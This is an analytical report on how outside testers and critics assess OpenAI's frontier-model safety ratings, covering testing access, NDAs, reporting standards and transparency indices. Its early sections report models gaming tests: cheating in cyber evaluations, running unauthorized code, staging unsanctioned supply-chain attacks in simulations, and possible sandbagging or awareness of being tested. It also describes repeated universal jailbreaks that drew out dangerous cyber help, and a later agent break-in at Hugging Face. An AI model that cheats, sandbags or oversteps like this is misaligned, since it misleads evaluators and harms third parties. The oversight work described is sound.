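In every round of testing GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks that bypassed the safeguards and got dangerous cybersecurity help from the model. This was its most worrying result, and OpenAI reported it plainly. The institute often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

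OpenAI's 0% jailbreak success rate applies only to the best attack from its own automated searches, which took more than 700,000 GPU hours. The institute kept finding other jailbreaks, though it had help that a real attacker wouldn't get, such as the exact wording of the safety policy and live feedback from the filters. Four private companies or groups had similar access for over a month, and OpenAI reported that before launch it had dealt with everything they found. The institute's results are more informative because OpenAI doesn't name the four groups in that part of the card or describe their individual findings.

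The institute also caught Sol attempting to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. In one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. Cheating also occurs outside METR's tasks and in models other than Sol. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's blog index, reports such behavior in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. In September, the institute also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

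Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a greater danger when ruling out a capability because it makes the model look less capable. OpenAI's summary of work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that Sol's accuracy didn't fall when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. That offers some reassurance. But in another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands what testers want to learn may behave well for reasons that won't apply outside the test.

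Apollo also found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have detected the tests less often, or detected them without mentioning it. OpenAI included this caveat in the card.

### Why these checks are limited

Testers usually have little time. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and only a week with the updated versions. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13. Those four days were enough to show that the model could break in, but a failure would have been weak evidence that it couldn't. The institute's research, listed in its blog index, found that giving AI agents more computing power changes how capable they appear.

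OpenAI also decides which versions testers get, and it has been fairly generous. METR received the final version of Sol, a railfree version and the model's full reasoning, all of which help in judging whether a low score reflects inability. But the institute could read only Sol's full reasoning, not that of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so it advised caution about comparisons that relied on the models' reasoning.

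A more serious problem is that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve its post. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential information, not approving its conclusions, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything that relied only on information now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

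There is a good case for some review, since testers who see confidential details might reveal them by accident. A narrower contract could protect those details and still guarantee testers the right to publish their overall conclusions. Without that guarantee, readers can't know whether an unfavorable report would have reached them.

Neither METR nor Irregular says in its write-up whether OpenAI paid for the work. The AI Security Institute is part of a British government department, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI for funding, but it depends on the company for early access. A tester that needs such access has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if it receives no fee. SecureBio addresses part of this concern by reviewing its own work against a published standard for independent assessments. It accepted OpenAI's suggestions on how to bring out the models' full abilities but kept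 control of its methods.

Capability tests alone do not check OpenAI's determination, even if the tester has unlimited time and complete freedom to publish. METR's list of what OpenAI gave it includes neither the internal Capabilities Report nor the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning. METR's view that Sol was below Critical and the institute's view that Astra had reached Critical are opinions about the models' capability levels, and they don't show whether OpenAI weighed its own evidence properly.

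### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR had wider access when it assessed OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It used the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

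An estimate like this comes much closer to testing a self-improvement rating than METR's work on Sol did. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is a sustained fivefold speed-up in AI progress, which nobody can measure by giving a model coding tasks. METR's figure for Anthropic uses a different baseline and a different measure, so readers can't directly compare a twofold speed-up with a fivefold one. But a similar study at OpenAI could show roughly how far OpenAI was from its threshold.

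METR also used internal data to check Anthropic's public statements, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

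The public received METR's estimate without most of its support, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up their own research. That is plausible, and the same reason would apply to many of OpenAI's internal records. METR now has a chance to catch errors in Anthropic's account, but readers who doubt METR's estimate have very little to test it against.

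## How have independent reviewers judged the published evidence?

People without special access to OpenAI's models have been trying to check its ratings from public documents since at least 2024. Several credit OpenAI with publishing more about its tests than most other developers do. But reviewers have rarely been able to confirm that a model was below a threshold, and have found it easier to dispute whether OpenAI follows the wording of its own policy.

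### Righetti's analysis of o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and rated it Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, meaning that it could help experts but not novices. OpenAI reasoned that a novice would need hands-on laboratory skills that the model couldn't replace. It was developing a test of those skills with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before finishing the test and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

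Luca Righetti, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, examined the three tests a month later. He argued that a test can rule out a capability if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it, and that none of the three met both conditions.

ProtocolQA asks what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. This is probably easier than coaching a novice through real experiments, so a clear failure would have suggested that o1-preview couldn't do the coaching either. But o1-preview scored 81%, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. The test's creators had published the human score, but OpenAI left it out of its system card.

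On the tacit-knowledge test, a near-final version of the model scored 69.1%. OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had fallen short of experts. Righetti pointed out that difficult multiple-choice tests often contain wrong or disputed answers. In one well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had uncontroversially correct answers. If the tacit-knowledge test had similar faults, 69% might have matched an expert's score.

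The model scored well below the experts on the third test, which covered planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA. It scored 39.4%, compared with 60% for the experts and 20% for guessing. However, the experts had specialized DNA software and could work through each problem in stages, while the model had to answer in one go without the software. The questions were also designed for professional research and may be harder than the work some weapons require, so a model could fail the test and still be useful to a novice.

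Righetti noticed that four of the five results OpenAI reported on this test were 39.4%. The full test has 41 questions, and no score out of 41 gives that percentage. Thirteen out of 33 does, so OpenAI may have used only part of the test.

Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview was High, and he wasn't sure that OpenAI could either. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make his analysis possible, which he said other companies had not done.

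He also complained that most of the scores came from a version of the model that was still in training. The same problem came up when OpenAI released the full o1 in December. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an explanation from an OpenAI employee, posting as Roon, that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier version that was worse at following instructions. Roon added that the tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to measure their capabilities strictly. But a weaker version is the wrong one to test for that purpose, because its failures don't show that the released model would fail too.

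### What later cards added

OpenAI has since filled several of the gaps that Righetti identified. In the o3 card of April 2025, it gave expert scores for an open-ended version of ProtocolQA and for tacit knowledge. Righetti's suspicion about the tacit-knowledge test was partly right. Assuming the test didn't change, o1-preview's score of 69.1% was higher than a strong individual expert's 63% but lower than the experts' consensus score of 80%.

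In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* also gave refusal rates for the tacit-knowledge test. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused, or left out the dangerous part of its answer, on 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Without those figures, readers might have thought that GPT-5.2 Thinking had less knowledge.

The expert scores still don't show how well a novice would do with the model's help. Righetti compared two results that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. In a randomized study, novices improved from 20–30% to 50–70% with the model's help. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on what seemed to be the same kind of questions. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between. But if it is even roughly right, a low score for a model working alone is poor evidence that the model can't help people.

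### Do the reports support the companies' claims?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that the companies mostly didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that the models were safe.

Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI didn't explain how it had decided that o3 was only "on the cusp" of High in biology, or what results would have changed that decision. He wrote that o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the four biology tests. This slightly overstates the result on ProtocolQA, where o3 fell short of the experts' consensus, but his objection doesn't depend on that test.

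He made a similar argument about cybersecurity. OpenAI rated its models below High partly because they couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional hacking challenges. Deep research had solved 70% of these without using the internet, and OpenAI hadn't said how many would be sufficient.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models' capabilities by eliciting them poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although a real user can try several times and keep the best result. When Google DeepMind recalculated one of its scores to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

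One reviewer's examples from OpenAI's competitors show that OpenAI wasn't unusually secretive. Google DeepMind gave no human scores for comparison with its biology results. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. For one set of simulated networks, it reported only that its new model had done better than the old one.

#### What the 2026 thresholds settle

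Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and thought this "should be easy". OpenAI has done part of it by publishing thresholds for its main biology tests, but hasn't explained how it combines the results.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card has the clearest explanation of how OpenAI moved from test results to a new cybersecurity rating. OpenAI had studied past incidents and concluded that severe harm required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out a whole attack, and doing so consistently. It matched each skill with a test, and falling short on any one would have kept the model below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could no longer rule out that level.

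The text of the card doesn't give the thresholds, but readers can estimate one. OpenAI wrote that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough for High. OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on it and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. If OpenAI judged consistency by this test alone, the threshold lies between those two scores.

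That gap is narrow enough to be luck. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts per model, and the models succeeded about 89 and 92 times. Three extra successes could easily happen by chance. OpenAI was right to be cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is then unclear why it was confident that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High. Readers can ask this only because OpenAI published both scores and its reasons.

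Stein-Perlman's criticism still applies almost unchanged to self-improvement, where OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds. He doesn't appear to have reviewed the 2026 cards in the same way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he last updated his two websites on AI companies' safety practices and claims in September 2025.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Critics such as Righetti and Stein-Perlman chose their own criteria for judging a card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common list of what companies should report, which would also let reviewers compare them. Its eight authors include Righetti and staff of METR and SecureBio. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

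STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, not red-teaming or trials with human participants. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups, but some are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28.

| Group | What a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The threat and capability concerned, the results that would rule the capability in or out, and an example question with an answer |
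| Test design and grading | The number and type of questions, how the developer set and checked the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used to bring out its ability |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
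| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they did and under what conditions, or a reason for not using people |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have disproved it, a forecast, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

The standard measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could meet every criterion for a test that had nothing to do with making a weapon, although readers would then have enough information to notice the problem.

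STREAM also allows developers to leave hazardous details out of their public reports if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party.

#### How OpenAI's o3 card scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Two of the three reviewers usually scored each test independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

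For ProtocolQA, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria. For the long-form questions about making a biological threat, it met 8 of 22. The best-reported test in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. On its better-reported tests, OpenAI did at least as well as its competitors but still left out nearly half of what the standard asks for. All three reports predate STREAM, so the companies did not know about the standard when they wrote them.

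Reed and colleagues also found that the test format OpenAI used had concealed an improvement from o1 to o3. Both models scored 59% on the single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test. When SecureBio tested them on the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

These figures look even more significant now that OpenAI has published a 31% threshold for the harder version. Both models would have exceeded it, although OpenAI had rated both below High. The questions may have changed slightly, and exceeding the threshold on one test doesn't settle a rating. But readers in April 2025 could not have known that o3 was well above what OpenAI would later call an indicative threshold.

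All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They lacked example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. On the last point, Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI already set indicative thresholds internally and suggested publishing them. They wanted each company to set out beforehand what evidence would suggest a higher risk than it expected, but didn't want to force companies into rigid rules.

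OpenAI's 2026 biology thresholds partly address this, but the gaps in example questions and elicitation remain. Nobody appears to have published a full STREAM assessment of any of OpenAI's 2026 cards.

Other researchers have proposed reporting formats that cover more than biology. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on who carried out an evaluation, and finds that most reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) proposes another format for AI evaluations.

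### How OpenAI compares with other developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Most of the questions cover topics other than dangerous capabilities, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported that the average score fell from 58 to about 41 in a year. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. Part of the decline may come from changes in the scoring, because the researchers replaced many questions and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored several others more strictly. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

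OpenAI did far better on risk than on most other subjects in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which gives the company's score on each question for o3. The company earned only 2 of the first 46 points, which mostly concern how it built the model and what the model can do, but 9 of the next 12, which concern risks, safeguards and release.

| Question about o3 | Point? | Scorers' reason |
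|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI evaluate the risks and publish the results at release? | Yes | It published quantitative results for the risks it had listed |
| Can outsiders reproduce the risk evaluations? | No | Its public code doesn't cover some of them, such as the simulated networks |
| Did it disclose outside evaluations before release, with their terms? | No | It named evaluators but gave no terms or payments |
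| Did it disclose who it had contracted to evaluate risks? | Yes | It named two parties |
| Did it disclose how well its safeguards work? | Yes | It compared models with and without them |
| Can outsiders reproduce the tests of safeguards? | No | It disclosed no code or prompts |
| Did it disclose its risk thresholds? | Yes | The Framework covers the harms and what would delay or block a release |

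Whether OpenAI gets credit for thresholds depends heavily on how the question is worded. It earned the index's point for the Framework's definitions of High and Critical, without publishing indicative thresholds for o3's tests. Under STREAM, the o3 card got no credit on the criterion for explaining what would have changed its conclusion. A reader who saw only the index might think OpenAI had published the thresholds needed to check its rating.

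The two missing points on reproducibility matter more for checking a rating. OpenAI argued that it had released its evaluation software and many of its tests were public. The scorers accepted that this helps with some tests but required enough code and prompts to reproduce all the risk results. That standard is demanding for biology, where publishing every prompt could be dangerous, but more reasonable for many of the self-improvement tests.

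No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared yet. The closest recent comparison is one the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence it had collected up to June 3, before the GPT-5.6 card came out. Anthropic led in information sharing, while OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers.

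| Comparison | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues: STREAM criteria at least partly met for one test, spring 2025 | 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Wan and colleagues: change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Down 14 | Down 5 | Down 6 (Google) |
| Future of Life Institute: risk assessment, July 2026 | C+ (highest score) | C+ | C+ |
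| Future of Life Institute: information sharing, July 2026 | B- | B+ | B- |

OpenAI is among the more open developers, but it doesn't lead on everything. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic earned every disclosure point that OpenAI earned except two, which covered bug bounties and the policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic also earned points that OpenAI did not. It had published thresholds for individual biology tests by spring 2025, before OpenAI did.

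The top grade in risk assessment was a C+, which is a weak endorsement, and these grades can't establish whether any rating is correct. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It recommends, among other things, that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

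In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex but argued that the company hadn't done what the rating required.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the watchdog group's claim that OpenAI didn't appear to have put misalignment safeguards in place before release. The Framework requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

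OpenAI replied that the group had misread the Framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify it in the model's system card, where it wrote that the extra safeguards apply only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

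Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Midas Project's objection is stronger, because a requirement doesn't constrain a company much if the company can reinterpret it in the document that announces a model.

The complaint didn't depend on test scores, because OpenAI had published both the requirement and the rating that triggered it. Righetti, by contrast, had to find human scores elsewhere, judge how difficult each test was and guess at the effect of better tools, and he still couldn't say whether the rating was right.

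But OpenAI's defense shifted the dispute from wording back to whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project would have needed evidence that it did, and pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks of autonomous work. That is suggestive, but nobody had published a score that would count as long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

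OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it concluded that the model fell short of long-range autonomy and that the safeguards weren't required. In the same card, OpenAI described the model as able to take on "long-running tasks" and make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". Those phrases may describe something less than long-range autonomy, but a reader could reasonably ask what the difference is.

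The California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine appears to have followed by early December. A similar complaint would probably be harder to bring under SB 53 now that OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for that law.

The Midas Project raised the matter again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident involved later models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI can't easily repeat its earlier defense, that the model lacked long-range autonomy, for agents that worked independently for days.
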